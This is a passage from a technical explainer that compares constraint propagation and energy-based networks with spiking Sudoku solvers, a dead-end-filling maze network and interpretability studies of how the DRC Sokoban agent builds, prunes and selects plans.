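Each round multiplies a label's weight, p_i(λ), by 1 + q_i(λ), where q_i(λ) is the support the label gets from neighbouring objects. It then rescales the weights at each object so they add up to 1. Suppose a line has two possible labels, each with a weight of 0.5, and its neighbours give one label support of +0.2 and the other −0.2. After one round the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If the support stays the same, after ten rounds they are about 0.98 and 0.02.

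The weaker label, now at 0.02, could still recover if the neighbouring labels changed, whereas a deletion in AC-3 is permanent within a run. The value does not show whether the label was ever stronger, since a label that was weak from the start could also be at 0.02. If the process settles on the triangular hole, it has suppressed seven other possible interpretations.

Rosenfeld and colleagues did not say precisely what kind of consistency the nonlinear version achieves. Hummel and Zucker defined it explicitly in 1983, as Zhuang, Haralick and Joo recount in *A Simplex Like Algorithm for Relaxation Labeling Process*. Other researchers recast the process as minimising a measure of how badly the labels fit together, which brings it close to Hopfield's approach.

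### Using noise to leave bad states

Hopfield and Tank noted that their network could not recover from a local minimum. One remedy is to let units sometimes change in ways that raise the energy E. In a common version, the network visits each state with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where the *temperature* T sets the amount of noise.

In the two-route example, at a temperature of 1, the network selects route A alone 38 per cent of the time, route B alone 35 per cent, neither 14 per cent and both 13 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, it selects A about 73 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent, and the other two states almost disappear. Lowering the temperature reduces noise, which favours the better route and enforces the rule more strictly, but also makes switching between routes rarer. To get from B to A one unit at a time, the network must pass through "neither" or "both", so its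 energy has to rise by at least 0.9. Noise also makes discarding a route temporary, since the losing route keeps coming back.

Habenschuss, Jonke and Maass (2013), in *Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models*, built a Sudoku solver from simulated *spiking* neurons, which communicate through brief pulses like neurons in the brain. The network has four neurons for each possible digit in each cell. Every neuron belongs to four *winner-takes-all* circuits, in which competing neurons inhibit one another so that only the strongest stays active. These circuits enforce the rules that a cell holds one digit and that a digit appears only once in each row, column and three-by-three box.

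The neurons for the digits printed in the puzzle receive strong input and silence every conflicting neuron. If this leaves only one possible digit in a cell, its neurons start firing and silence further rivals, which is a form of constraint propagation. When several digits remain, whichever neurons fire first set a tentative digit, which also inhibits its rivals. A silent neuron may therefore stand for an option ruled out by a printed digit or for a correct answer suppressed by a tentative one, and it is equally silent in both cases. A constraint solver also makes both unconditional deletions and deletions that depend on a guess, but it can record which is which.

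On a hard puzzle with 26 printed digits, the network first reached the solution after an average of 29 seconds of simulated time. After about five seconds, roughly 90 per cent of its digits were correct on average. But it was fully correct only about 2 per cent of the time, because the noise that helped it find the solution also made it leave again.

*Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Jonke, Habenschuss and Maass, 2016) describes a circuit that detects how many rules the network satisfies. When nearly all are satisfied, the circuit lowers the network's effective temperature, which holds the solution in place. In a test on a satisfiability problem with 50 true-or-false variables and 218 clauses, the network found a solution that satisfied every clause and kept it.

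Jonke and colleagues also found that spikes help a network cross energy barriers. In their model, a neuron counts as on for 10 milliseconds after a spike and then turns off, however strong its input. Neurons that support one another therefore keep turning off briefly, which gives competing neurons a chance to become active. They compared the spiking network with a Boltzmann machine, an older kind of noisy network, using the same energy function for both. On two travelling salesman problems with 38 and 39 cities, the spiking network needed fewer changes of state to find tours of a given quality. They noted that other search methods are generally much more efficient on ordinary computers, so the advantage matters mainly for hardware built around spikes.

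Several groups have put such solvers on that kind of hardware. *Spiking Analog VLSI Neuron Assemblies as Constraint Satisfaction Problem Solvers* (2015) describes a chip that solves four-by-four Sudoku with one neuron for each digit in each cell. *Using Stochastic Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Fonseca Guerra and Furber, 2017) provides software for running noisy solvers on a larger machine. *NeuroRing* (2026) reports correct solutions to three Sudoku puzzles with one set of parameters, but notes that other puzzles may need different ones.

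A network can also avoid getting stuck without noise. In *Solving constraint-satisfaction problems with distributed neocortical-like neuronal networks* (2018), Rutishauser, Slotine and Douglas used units whose activity has no upper limit. Mutual excitation makes rule-breaking states unstable, so the network leaves them, and inhibition steers it towards states that obey the rules. They proved that the network always solves certain map-colouring problems.

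### How much of a Sudoku solver a network can learn

People wired the rules into all of these spiking solvers by hand. Gao and Huang (2026), in *What must be built in?*, asked how much of a solver a small spiking network could learn instead. They used four-by-four Sudoku, which has only 288 complete grids. Every four-by-four puzzle with a single solution can be solved by finding all the cells that have only one possible digit left, filling them in, and repeating. Each repetition is called a *wave*, and a puzzle needs between one and five.

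They first built a solver by hand to check that spiking neurons could do the task. It has 64 neurons for the possible digits, 64 more that confirm digits, and 640 inhibitory connections. Each digit inhibits ten alternatives: the same digit in seven other cells, and the three other digits in its own cell. It does so only when it is the only digit left in its cell, so it rules out only impossible alternatives. The circuit solved all 200 test puzzles. In the network of Habenschuss and colleagues, by contrast, a digit can inhibit alternatives merely because it fired first.

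Gao and Huang then trained networks that had to learn the rules from examples, and varied two kinds of help. One was an external loop, a program that writes the network's digits onto the board and runs the network again. The other was training on the result of each wave instead of only the finished grid. They tested the networks on new puzzles, some with solution grids that had appeared in training and some with solution grids that had not.

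| Spiking network | Solved, new grids | Solved, familiar grids |
|---|---|---|
| External loop, trained on single waves | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| External loop, trained on finished grids | 69.1% | 87.8% |
| Internal feedback, trained on successive waves | 69.4% | 97.4% |
| Internal feedback, trained on finished grids | 55.8% | 90.5% |
| Single pass, trained on finished grids | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Only the network with both kinds of help did almost equally well on new and familiar grids. The gaps in the other rows suggest that those networks partly recalled grids from training instead of working out the digits. Non-spiking networks ranked in a similar order, but when their input had no noise, internal feedback and training on waves were enough to solve 92.6 per cent of puzzles on new grids, so the external loop was less important for them.

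In a separate test, even the best spiking network left a wrong digit on the board in 1.5 per cent of puzzles. The loop only fills empty cells, so it can't undo a mistake. The study also provides little evidence about guessing and backtracking, because four-by-four puzzles never require them.

Gao and Huang also used rewards to train a spiking network that placed one digit at a time. It earned a point for completing the board and lost one for an illegal move or a dead end. It solved 60.8 per cent of puzzles on new grids, and in another 30.4 per cent it made only legal moves but reached a dead end. The same network solved every puzzle when the researchers trained it to imitate a rule that always fills the cell with the fewest legal digits. It could therefore represent a safe method, but did not fully learn it from game outcomes. When the researchers rewarded each move that filled a cell with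 its only legal digit and penalised all other moves, the network solved 89.5 per cent.

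## How the Sokoban network builds, prunes and selects plans

The DRC learned Sokoban from rewards alone, without being given the rules or any built-in inhibition between rival options, so researchers have to study its activations and weights to find out how it discards a plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a copy of DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights, trained for two billion moves on 900,000 levels. It solves 99.3 per cent of the standard test levels, but 76.6 per cent of a medium-difficulty set and 42.8 per cent of a hard one.

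### The recurrent layers

An *encoder* turns the image of the board into a stack of grids, which three recurrent layers then process. These are *ConvLSTM* (convolutional long short-term memory) layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights, called a *kernel*, at every square, so whatever the network has learned about pushing a box to the right applies all over the board. The kernels in the recurrent layers cover three squares by three, which means each square receives input from itself and its eight neighbours.

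At each tick, a layer computes four grids of numbers for each of its 32 channels: i, j, f and o. Each of them, written g below, starts from a weighted sum:

S_g = W_ge ∗ e + W_g1 ∗ h_below + W_g2 ∗ h_prev + b_g

The layer then combines them:

i = tanh(S_i), j = σ(S_j), f = σ(S_f), o = tanh(S_o)

c = f ⊙ c_prev + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

The symbols have these meanings:

- e is the encoded board.
- h_below is the output of the layer below at the same tick. The first layer has none below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick.
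- h_prev and c_prev are the layer's own h and c from the previous tick.
- W_ge, W_g1 and W_g2 are kernels, b_g is a constant, and ∗ means applying a kernel at every square.
- tanh squeezes a number into the range from −1 to 1, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.
- ⊙ multiplies two grids square by square.

The grid i holds new content, and j sets how much of it enters the *cell state*, c. The *forget gate*, f, sets how much of the old cell state remains. The *output gate*, o, scales the updated cell state to give h, which feeds into the other layers and the next tick.

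In the original equations of Guez and colleagues, the output gate used σ, so it could only reduce a value. With tanh, the gate can also be negative, which reverses the sign of the cell state's value. The copy's pruning uses this sign reversal.

Guez and colleagues also gave each layer a map of the board's edge and a summary of the whole board, computed from the average and maximum of each channel. The summary sped up early learning but did not change the final performance. The layers' spatial layout mattered more. A version with ordinary LSTM layers, which have no spatial grid, solved 74 per cent of test levels after a billion steps, compared with 99 per cent for DRC(3,3).

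An LSTM normally keeps long-term information in its cell state, but this network relies on it surprisingly little. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every move, performance fell by 21 per cent. Replacing the forget gate with its average lowered performance by less than 3 per cent, whereas doing the same to i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any level. Most of the information about a plan therefore passes from one tick to the next through h, and a planned path lasts only as long as the kernels keep renewing it.

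### Path channels

The three layers have 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues compared each channel's activations with what the agent later did, and found that many of them are *path channels*. In a box-right channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. They list 20 channels for box movements. Other channels represent the agent's own movements or combine several directions, and 21 have no clear meaning.

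Some channels mark a planned move with a large negative number instead of a positive one, so "negative" below means the opposite of the sign a channel uses for a planned move. Many channels also store information a square or two away from the square it concerns, and the researchers corrected for this offset.

Short-term channels are best at predicting moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict later ones, including deferred pushes.

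The network also has to turn its plan for the boxes into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so one set of kernels copies the box-down plan into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels then extend paths from the agent to the box. Four more channels pick out the agent's next move, and another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the final layers read it.

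To check their labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current positions of objects and the moves made later. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66 per cent with the real activations, compared with 21 per cent for predictions from current positions alone. They consider 66 per cent a lower bound, partly because the moves actually made cannot account for activations that represent a rejected plan.

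### Tests of the path channels

If these channels carry the plan from move to move, preventing them from doing so should lower the network's solve rate. The researchers replaced the stored activations in a group of channels with values cached from a single step, so that the group could not build on earlier moves. On medium-difficulty levels, doing this to 59 planning channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

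The first group is larger, so some of the difference could come from the number of channels. A third test controlled for this by removing only 37 of the 59 planning channels, chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. This was about four times the 10.5 per cent drop from losing the same number of other channels. But that smaller drop also means that the labels do not capture everything the network carries forward.

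In another test, the researchers edited activations to make the agent take a different, randomly chosen action, and counted how often the agent took that action. The table compares their results with those for the 2024 probes.

| Edited activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
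| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The two probe scores are best cases. Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, because they had noticed in 2024 that the network resisted edits that would lead to an obvious dead end, such as pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. On average, edits succeeded 49.3 per cent of the time for the box probe and 7.1 per cent for the agent probe.

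The box-movement channels scored only slightly higher than the box probe's best case, and the margins of error overlap, so the table is not strong evidence that channels are a better way to steer the boxes. The channels' main advantage over a probe is that they are parts of the network itself, so the kernels connecting them can show how one activation caused another to fall, and not just that a route has disappeared.

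### Starting and extending a path

A plan starts in several places at once. The encoder and the first layer's kernels together cover a nine-by-nine area of squares, so each square receives information from up to four squares away. These kernels activate squares that lie ahead of a box or the agent in the channel's direction, and squares behind a target, from which a box could arrive. In the box-right channels, for example, this puts short segments to the right of boxes and to the left of targets.

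*Plan extension kernels* in the recurrent layers then lengthen these segments. Suppose a square is active in a box-right channel. The push will move the box one square right, so a forward kernel activates the next square on the right. The box must reach the first square before it can be pushed from there, so a backward kernel activates the square on the left. Paths therefore grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet.

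Both kernels continue a path in a straight line. Turn kernels connect channels for different directions, so an active square in a box-right channel can also activate a square in a box-down channel. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard these kernels as part of a learned model of Sokoban, since they encode where a box will be after a push. The pattern is clear when the kernels are averaged, but when the researchers plotted the individual kernels from one box-down channel to another, many had the ideal pattern and most did not. The mechanism is spread over many irregular parts, and "the backward kernel" is shorthand for their combined effect.

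Building a path this way takes time, and the agent sometimes gains time by walking in circles. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five moves. The decoded plan grew by about 2.0 squares per move during a cycle, compared with 1.4 at matching points outside cycles. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. The cycles therefore seem mostly to give the network time to compute, although each move loses the agent 0.1 points.

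### Stopping at walls and targets

On their own, the extension kernels would continue a path past its proper end. In one box-right channel, they add activation on the squares occupied by the box and the target. The encoder and some channels that mark targets contribute negatively on those squares, which cancels the excess. Similar negative contributions stop paths at walls.

Negative contributions also remove moves that the agent has already made. When the agent or a box reaches a new square, kernels that detect it there cancel the activation for the step just taken. An activation that disappears from a path channel may therefore represent a completed move or a discarded one, and only the board's history shows which.

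At a wall, the negative contribution can more than cancel the path and make the activation negative. The equation for h suggests how this could happen only once a path has arrived. In an invented example, an arriving path raises the cell state at a square to 0.5. On open floor, with an output gate of 0.8, h is 0.8 × tanh(0.5), or about 0.37. On a wall, with an output gate of −0.8, h is about −0.37. If no path has arrived and the cell state is close to zero, h is also close to zero whatever the output gate is, so a wall would have little effect on plans that never touch it.

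The extension kernels act on negative activations as well as positive ones, so once the end of a path turns negative, they can carry the negative activation back along the path.

### Backtracking on the 20-by-20 level

The clearest example is the 20-by-20 level from the introduction. The recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but the final layers only fit the 10-by-10 boards used in training, so a small probe replaces the final layers and reads out the next move. The researchers labelled three squares D1, D2 and D3. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, gives the timing, numbering each move's ticks from 0 to 2.

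1. At step 1, tick 0, one path is growing forwards from the box and another backwards from the target.
2. The backward path reaches D1. The box could arrive there from above, through a push down, or from the left, through a push to the right. The network activates both options. The push down continues the path in a straight line, so it gets the larger weights and becomes much stronger. It suppresses the push to the right, and the path continues upwards.
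3. At D2 the path meets a wall and turns into a box-right channel. It continues along that channel until it meets another wall at D3.
4. By step 5, tick 1, the output gate at D3 is strongly negative, and so is the activation there. Extension kernels carry the negative activation from D3 towards D2.
5. The push down at D1 weakens. It no longer suppresses the push to the right as strongly, so that option rises and the path can grow to the left from D1.
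6. At step 9, tick 1, the channel shows a valid route.

The *forward* kernels carry the negative activation back from D3 because the network was building this path from the target towards the box. D3 was the last square the search reached, but the box would have reached it first. Undoing the search from D3 to D2 therefore means moving in the direction of the push, as the forward kernels do. On a path built forwards from a box, the backward kernels would carry the negative activation back.

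Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the activation at D3 from negative to positive, keeping its size the same. The network did not backtrack, and at step 9, tick 1, its plan ran to the right through the wall. In this case, then, the negative activation at the wall was necessary for the network to abandon the branch. The opening example of the short route had no test of this kind.

The test shows that changing the sign at D3 prevents the final outcome. It does not check every step in the sequence separately, so the explanation of what happens at D1 also relies on the weights and the recorded activations.

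The two branches at D1 also failed for different reasons. The push to the right was workable, but the push down outcompeted it in step 2. The push down was refuted later, when its path ran into the wall at D3, and the push to the right then recovered. Someone who saved only the activations at step 5 might have concluded that the network had rejected the route it eventually used.

### How often a negative neighbour causes pruning

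To test whether this mechanism is common beyond one level, the researchers searched 512 levels for cases in which a path activation dropped sharply after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. In each case, they forced the activation at the obstacle to be positive. This prevented the pruning in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term channels.

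The result for long-term channels is strong evidence that the 20-by-20 level is not an outlier. In short-term channels, the network pruned the path in about half of cases even without the negative neighbour, so pruning there does not always require it. This may be because rival directions inhibit one another in short-term channels but not in long-term ones, so a competing direction could still suppress a path that has lost its negative neighbour.

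These percentages do not measure the share of all discarded plans that the mechanism explains, because the researchers selected cases that already looked like backtracking, with a sharp drop following a negative neighbour. The intervention could succeed in 85.1 per cent of these cases even if they made up only a tenth of all discarded plans. Estimating the overall share would require collecting discarded plans without regard to negative neighbours and running the same intervention on all of them.

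### Choosing between two workable routes

On the introduction's level with two equally good routes, the network drops one even though neither runs into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this to the kernels that connect short-term box channels for different directions. Activity for one direction tends to reduce activity for the others at the same square, while each direction reinforces itself. This winner-takes-all mechanism resembles those in the hand-built Sudoku networks, but the Sokoban network learned it in training.

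In the fully trained network, the average weight is about 0.5 from a direction to itself and about −0.2 from one direction to another. A simplified calculation shows how these weights could turn a small lead into a clear win. Suppose that two directions have activations a and b at the same square, and that each update gives

a′ = 0.5a − 0.2b

b′ = 0.5b − 0.2a

Adding and subtracting these equations gives a′ + b′ = 0.3(a + b) and a′ − b′ = 0.7(a − b). Each update therefore multiplies the gap between a and b, as a fraction of their total, by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If a starts at 0.52 and b at 0.48, b falls below zero on the fourth update. The calculation leaves out all other inputs, including those that keep the winning path from fading, so it illustrates the principle but does not predict how long the real network takes.

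When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the losing route normally disappears because the other route inhibits it. In the two-route network from the previous section, the winner depended on which unit updated first. In the Sokoban network, activations are graded, so the route with a small early lead wins. This is usually the route that connects to the target first, which favours shorter routes.

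### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this. They probed the network for a representation of each plan's value and could not find one. The waiting time the network needed on a level also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

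Taufeeque and colleagues later found two routes active at the same time and a mechanism that selects between them, which changes part of that picture. They argue that path activations work like values, because the extension kernels pass favorable and unfavorable information along a path and the winner-takes-all mechanism keeps the path with the strongest activation. On this basis, they describe the network as a mesa-optimizer.

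There is good evidence that the network generates and selects plans, but it evaluates them crudely. An activation can reflect whether a path has support from a box or target and whether it has run into an obstacle, but not how long the path is. Shorter routes have an advantage only because they tend to connect to the target sooner. This process can reasonably be called search if a rough measure of promise counts as a value, but the term would be misleading if it suggested that the network calculates and compares the total reward of each complete plan.

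### Other training runs

To check whether the mechanism was an accident of one training run, the researchers trained four more copies of DRC(3,3) from different random starting weights. They identified the channels automatically, labeling each by how well it predicted future moves. In each new network, they found 21 to 28 box-movement channels, 6 to 8 agent-movement channels, and both short-term and long-term channels.

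The averaged extension kernels had the same forward and backward pattern in every network. Most of the networks also had the clear winner-takes-all pattern, with positive weights within a direction and negative or weaker weights between directions. This is good evidence that training this architecture on Sokoban tends to produce the same parts, but weaker evidence that those parts function the same way, because the comparison covers channels and weights and does not repeat the test at the wall.

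Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at saved versions of the original network to find out when the winner-takes-all pattern appeared. They used a score that compares the average weight within a direction, "self", with the average weight between directions, "cross":

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The score was about −1 early in training, when both weights were close to zero. It rose sharply to +1 between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through the two billion steps of training. The score is +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are, so the signs were in place by 19 million steps, but the weights continued to grow long afterwards. Most of the benefit of extra thinking time also appeared early, by 70 million steps according to the 2024 study.

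### Behaviour that remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and switching between boxes is one of two kinds of behaviour they list as unexplained. The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to a second box and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. The path channels show a route for each box, but the researchers do not know how the network determines when to switch.

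The other gap, which matters more for understanding discarded plans, is why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent one square can change which plan the network selects. This can happen even when the change seems irrelevant and the new plan is not the best one. Winner-takes-all explains how a small difference in activation can decide between two routes, but not why those changes to the board produce the difference. The researchers can therefore sometimes show which activation suppressed a route without being able to explain, in terms of the puzzle, why that route lost.

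## Where inhibitory pruning matches constraint propagation and where it does not

Pruning in the Sokoban network resembles constraint propagation when negative activation spreads back from a wall. When one workable route suppresses another, the pruning looks more like an energy-based network settling into one of its stable states. The table compares both kinds of pruning with these processes.

| | Arc consistency | Sokoban: pruning from a wall | Sokoban: winner-takes-all | Energy-based network |
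|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it remove? | values with no support left | paths that have run into an obstacle | directions with a stronger rival at the same square | options whose total input is negative |
| Is the removal always justified? | yes | not guaranteed | no | no |
| Can a removed option return? | not within a run | yes | yes | yes |
| Does order affect the result? | no | unknown | yes, an early lead usually wins | yes |
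| How far does information travel per step? | across one rule | one square per layer, so up to nine per move | it stays at the same square | to every connected unit |
| What stops it? | every remaining value has support | no known guarantee, and the agent moves after three ticks | no known guarantee, and the agent moves after three ticks | no single change would lower the energy |

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the network with classical search algorithms and compare its activations with a value function. The comparisons with arc consistency and energy descent are inferences from their equations and experiments.

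### A maze network that fills in dead ends

A maze-solving network comes closer to arc consistency than the Sokoban network does. It takes a picture of a maze with the start and goal marked in colour, and produces a black-and-white picture in which the path between them should be white. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and after training on 9-by-9 mazes it can solve much larger ones if it repeats the block more times.

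*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a network of this kind that seems to discard, on each pass, every position with only one neighbour left, except the start and the goal. It discards the last position in a dead end first. The position before it then has only one neighbour left, so the network discards that next, and continues back along the dead end until it reaches a junction with two other open branches. In a maze without loops, only the path from start to goal remains.

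This rule translates into a constraint satisfaction problem. Each position is a variable with two values, "in use" and "off", and the start and goal must be in use. Any other position in use must have at least two neighbours in use, one to arrive from and one to leave by. At a dead end, "in use" has no support, so a solver deletes it, which may remove the support for "in use" at the next position. The solver deletes "in use" at exactly the positions that the maze rule discards. AC-3 checks variables in pairs, whereas this rule links a position to all its neighbours at once, but both delete a value if no combination of the neighbours' remaining values supports it.

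AC-3 also works through a queue, while the network updates every position at once. Apt proved in *The Essence of Constraint Propagation* that any order of steps gives the same result as applying them all together, provided the order keeps returning to every step and each step meets two conditions. A step must be *inflationary*, which for a solver means it may delete values but never restore them. It must also be monotonic, as AC-3's steps are, because deleting a value never gives another value new support. Dead-end filling meets both conditions, because discarding a position can only reduce the number of neighbours that other positions have left.

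The description of the maze network comes from watching its output picture change from one pass to the next. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested this description on a larger scale in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They wrote a program that fills in dead ends and ran it and the network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, including some with loops. The two output pictures were identical for 98.8 per cent of the mazes.

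The network and dead-end filling also matched when both were wrong. Dead-end filling leaves loops in place because every position on a loop has two neighbours, and the network left them in its picture too. These shared mistakes are better evidence of a similar method than the shared successes, since any two good maze solvers would agree on the mazes they solve.

However, the network has not fully learned the rule. The start was a dead end in all of its training mazes. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several neighbours, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, although dead-end filling would still have solved them. Their comparison also covers only finished pictures, which a network could reach by other steps. They cite earlier work with some evidence that the intermediate steps match as well, but their own comparison includes no intervention like the one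 at the wall in Sokoban.

The resemblance also depends on the training mazes. New networks trained on data that included even a small share of mazes with loops were much more accurate overall. But they were worse at solving mazes larger than those in training, and the researchers could no longer identify an algorithm that matched their output.

### Where pruning from a wall differs from propagation

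On the 20-by-20 Sokoban level, the failure moved back from the wall at D3 towards the junction at D1, much as AC-3 moved the failure at C back to B and then to A. In both cases, the process starts at a real obstacle, passes through neighbours, and leads to a different choice at a junction. The similarity is close enough to explain why the network drops the branch, but the network lacks several properties that make constraint propagation safe.

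Arc consistency begins with every possible value and deletes some. The Sokoban network begins with short segments near boxes and targets, extends them, and can prune only what it has built. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, provided the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. A route may therefore be missing from the path channels because the network never built it, whereas a value missing from a solver's final domains is impossible under the rules and any current guesses.

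The two processes also combine evidence differently. In arc consistency, a value survives as long as it has one support in each neighbouring variable, however many other supports the solver has deleted. The Sokoban network adds up positive and negative contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path can continue from a square in three ways. Two are blocked and contribute −0.4 each, and the third leads to the target and contributes +0.5. Arc consistency would keep the square because of the third option, but the network's sum is −0.3, which would weaken the path through it. The equations do not guarantee that one good branch will outweigh several bad ones, although the real calculation also involves gates and other inputs, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not report this failure.

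Suppressed options can also return. At D1, the push to the right recovered when the push down weakened. This breaks both of Apt's conditions. The process is not inflationary, because an option came back, and it is not monotonic, because suppressing one option strengthened another. Without these conditions, there is no reason to expect every order of events to lead to the same plan.

The network needs this flexibility because it committed to the push down before detecting that the push led nowhere. A constraint solver must also restore values after a wrong guess, and in that respect what happened at D1 resembles propagation with backtracking more than propagation alone. But the solver has a list of what to restore, while the Sokoban network depends on the alternative growing again once the competing plan fades.

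Information travels at a similar pace in inhibitory pruning and constraint propagation. Each kernel in the Sokoban network can extend a plan by only one square, so three layers running three times can extend it by up to nine squares per move. Having channels for the same direction in several layers helps because each layer can extend the path further. On the 20-by-20 level, plans reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps of computation.

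### Paths that fade with distance

When a constraint solver makes a chain of deletions, the hundredth is as final as the first, but in the Sokoban network, activation weakens as a path gets longer. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards and solves the 20-by-20 level, but it fails when that level is enlarged to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. On the largest version, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the plan decay after about 10 to 15 squares. They found a similar limit on zig-zagging corridor levels, which the network solves up to 15 by 15.

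A recurrent network can represent a path and then discard it even though no obstacle blocked the path and no other path outcompeted it. Arc consistency has no equivalent way of eliminating an option.

To help the network solve larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied its recurrent kernels by a constant. These kernels are the weights through which each layer receives the output of the layer below and its own previous output. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25.

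A simplified calculation shows why a small change can have a large effect. If each square passes on 0.8 of its activation to the next, only about 0.035 of the original is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the fraction passed on to 0.96, which leaves about 0.54 after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activation would grow at every square until something else limited it.

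The paper gives the factor behind its success on a 40-by-40 level as 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in the appendix. The lower figure is more plausible, because the appendix also shows that with a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on the 40-by-40 version of the backtracking level and could not backtrack. Activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and apparently at random.

### Loops

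Arc consistency also has trouble with loops. In the route problem from the earlier AC-3 example, A could lead to B or D, B led only to a dead end at C, and D led to the target, T. Suppose A can also lead to a new cell, E, and E leads only to F, F only to G, and G only back to E. Any of the new cells can instead be off. Under a new rule, no two cells can lead to the same cell, so A and G cannot both lead to E.

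AC-3 deletes B→C and A→B as before, and then stops with these domains:

- A: A→D, A→E
- B: off
- C: off
- D: D→T, off
- E: E→F, off
- F: F→G, off
- G: G→E, off

No solution contains A→E, but it passes every check because each check looks at only two cells and the conflict involves more than two. A→E is compatible with E→F and with G being off. F→G supports E→F, and G→E supports F→G. G→E is compatible with A→D.

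The solver can find this immediately by guessing. If it tries A→E, G can no longer lead to E, so G must be off. F then has nowhere to lead, so it must be off too, and E must be off for the same reason. But A→E requires E to be on, so the guess fails.

The loop on the 40-by-40 Sokoban level looks similar to the one arc consistency leaves, since in both cases each part of the loop keeps the next in place, but the causes may be quite different. Arc consistency leaves its loop because no check gives a reason to delete it, and strength plays no role in those checks. The Sokoban loop appeared after researchers had increased the network's weights, and they did not establish why. The larger weights may have let activation sustain itself. In the simplified calculation, activation that goes once around a four-square loop returns at about 0.85 times its original strength with a factor of 1.2, but at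 1.57 times with a factor of 1.4.

The way the network builds plans should normally protect it from loops that are cut off from every box and target. A process that only spreads backwards from T would never reach E, F or G, because none of them leads to T. Arc consistency instead starts with those cells as possibilities and removes them only if a constraint rules them out.

### When the longer route wins

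Winner-takes-all differs more fundamentally from constraint propagation because it removes routes that work. Taufeeque and colleagues tested how it chooses between working routes on a level where a box could reach its target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right. They set the network's starting hidden state to contain both routes, with two squares missing from each.

The network completed both routes and then kept the left one, which was longer. The left route reached the target with a stronger activation, which the researchers attribute to the kernels that extend paths in a straight line. When they left three squares missing from the left route and two from the right, the network kept the shorter right route. So in this level, the network favoured the route that was closer to completion, and total length did not determine which one it kept.

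The longer route takes 13 pushes rather than 7, and the agent loses 0.1 points per push, so that route is worth 0.6 points less, ignoring any difference in walking distance between pushes. Arc consistency would have kept both routes, since neither breaks a rule, and left the choice to a search procedure. A solver that then picked one would mark its choice as a guess. Winner-takes-all also makes a choice that the rules do not force, but the path channels do not mark it as a guess.

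This is closer to the two-route energy network, in which the starting state could determine which route remained. The test covers only one level, with a starting state that the network might never produce by itself. It shows that winner-takes-all can discard the better route, but not how often this happens in ordinary play.

### Whether the Sokoban network has an energy function

Energy-based networks typically settle on one of several stable alternatives, but a network can do this without an energy function. Here, an energy function for the Sokoban network would assign each hidden state a number that never rises while the board stays the same. The usual proofs that such a function exists require several conditions, some of which the network does not meet.

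Parts of the network could have nearly symmetric weights. Within a box-right channel, for example, the forward and backward kernels would be symmetric if their weights were equal. But the weights between layers are not symmetric, because the three layers feed one another in a one-way cycle.

**No multiplicative gates.** Hopfield's units only add up weighted inputs, whereas the Sokoban network's gates multiply such sums together.

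For networks with graded units, *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism* (2025) requires symmetric connections and a strictly increasing activation function. The Sokoban network's activation functions, tanh and σ, are both strictly increasing.

**Updates one at a time.** All the squares in a layer update together, which breaks the condition in Hopfield's proof. However, *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* gives a different energy function for symmetric networks of on-off units that all update at once. For units that are 0 or 1, it can be written in terms of two successive states:

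L = −Σ_i Σ_j w_ij s_i(t+1) s_j(t) − Σ_i b_i [s_i(t+1) + s_i(t)]

L never rises, but it can stay the same while the network alternates between two states. In the two-route example, where simultaneous updates turned both units on and off forever, L stays at −1.9. A network with simultaneous updates can therefore still have an energy function.

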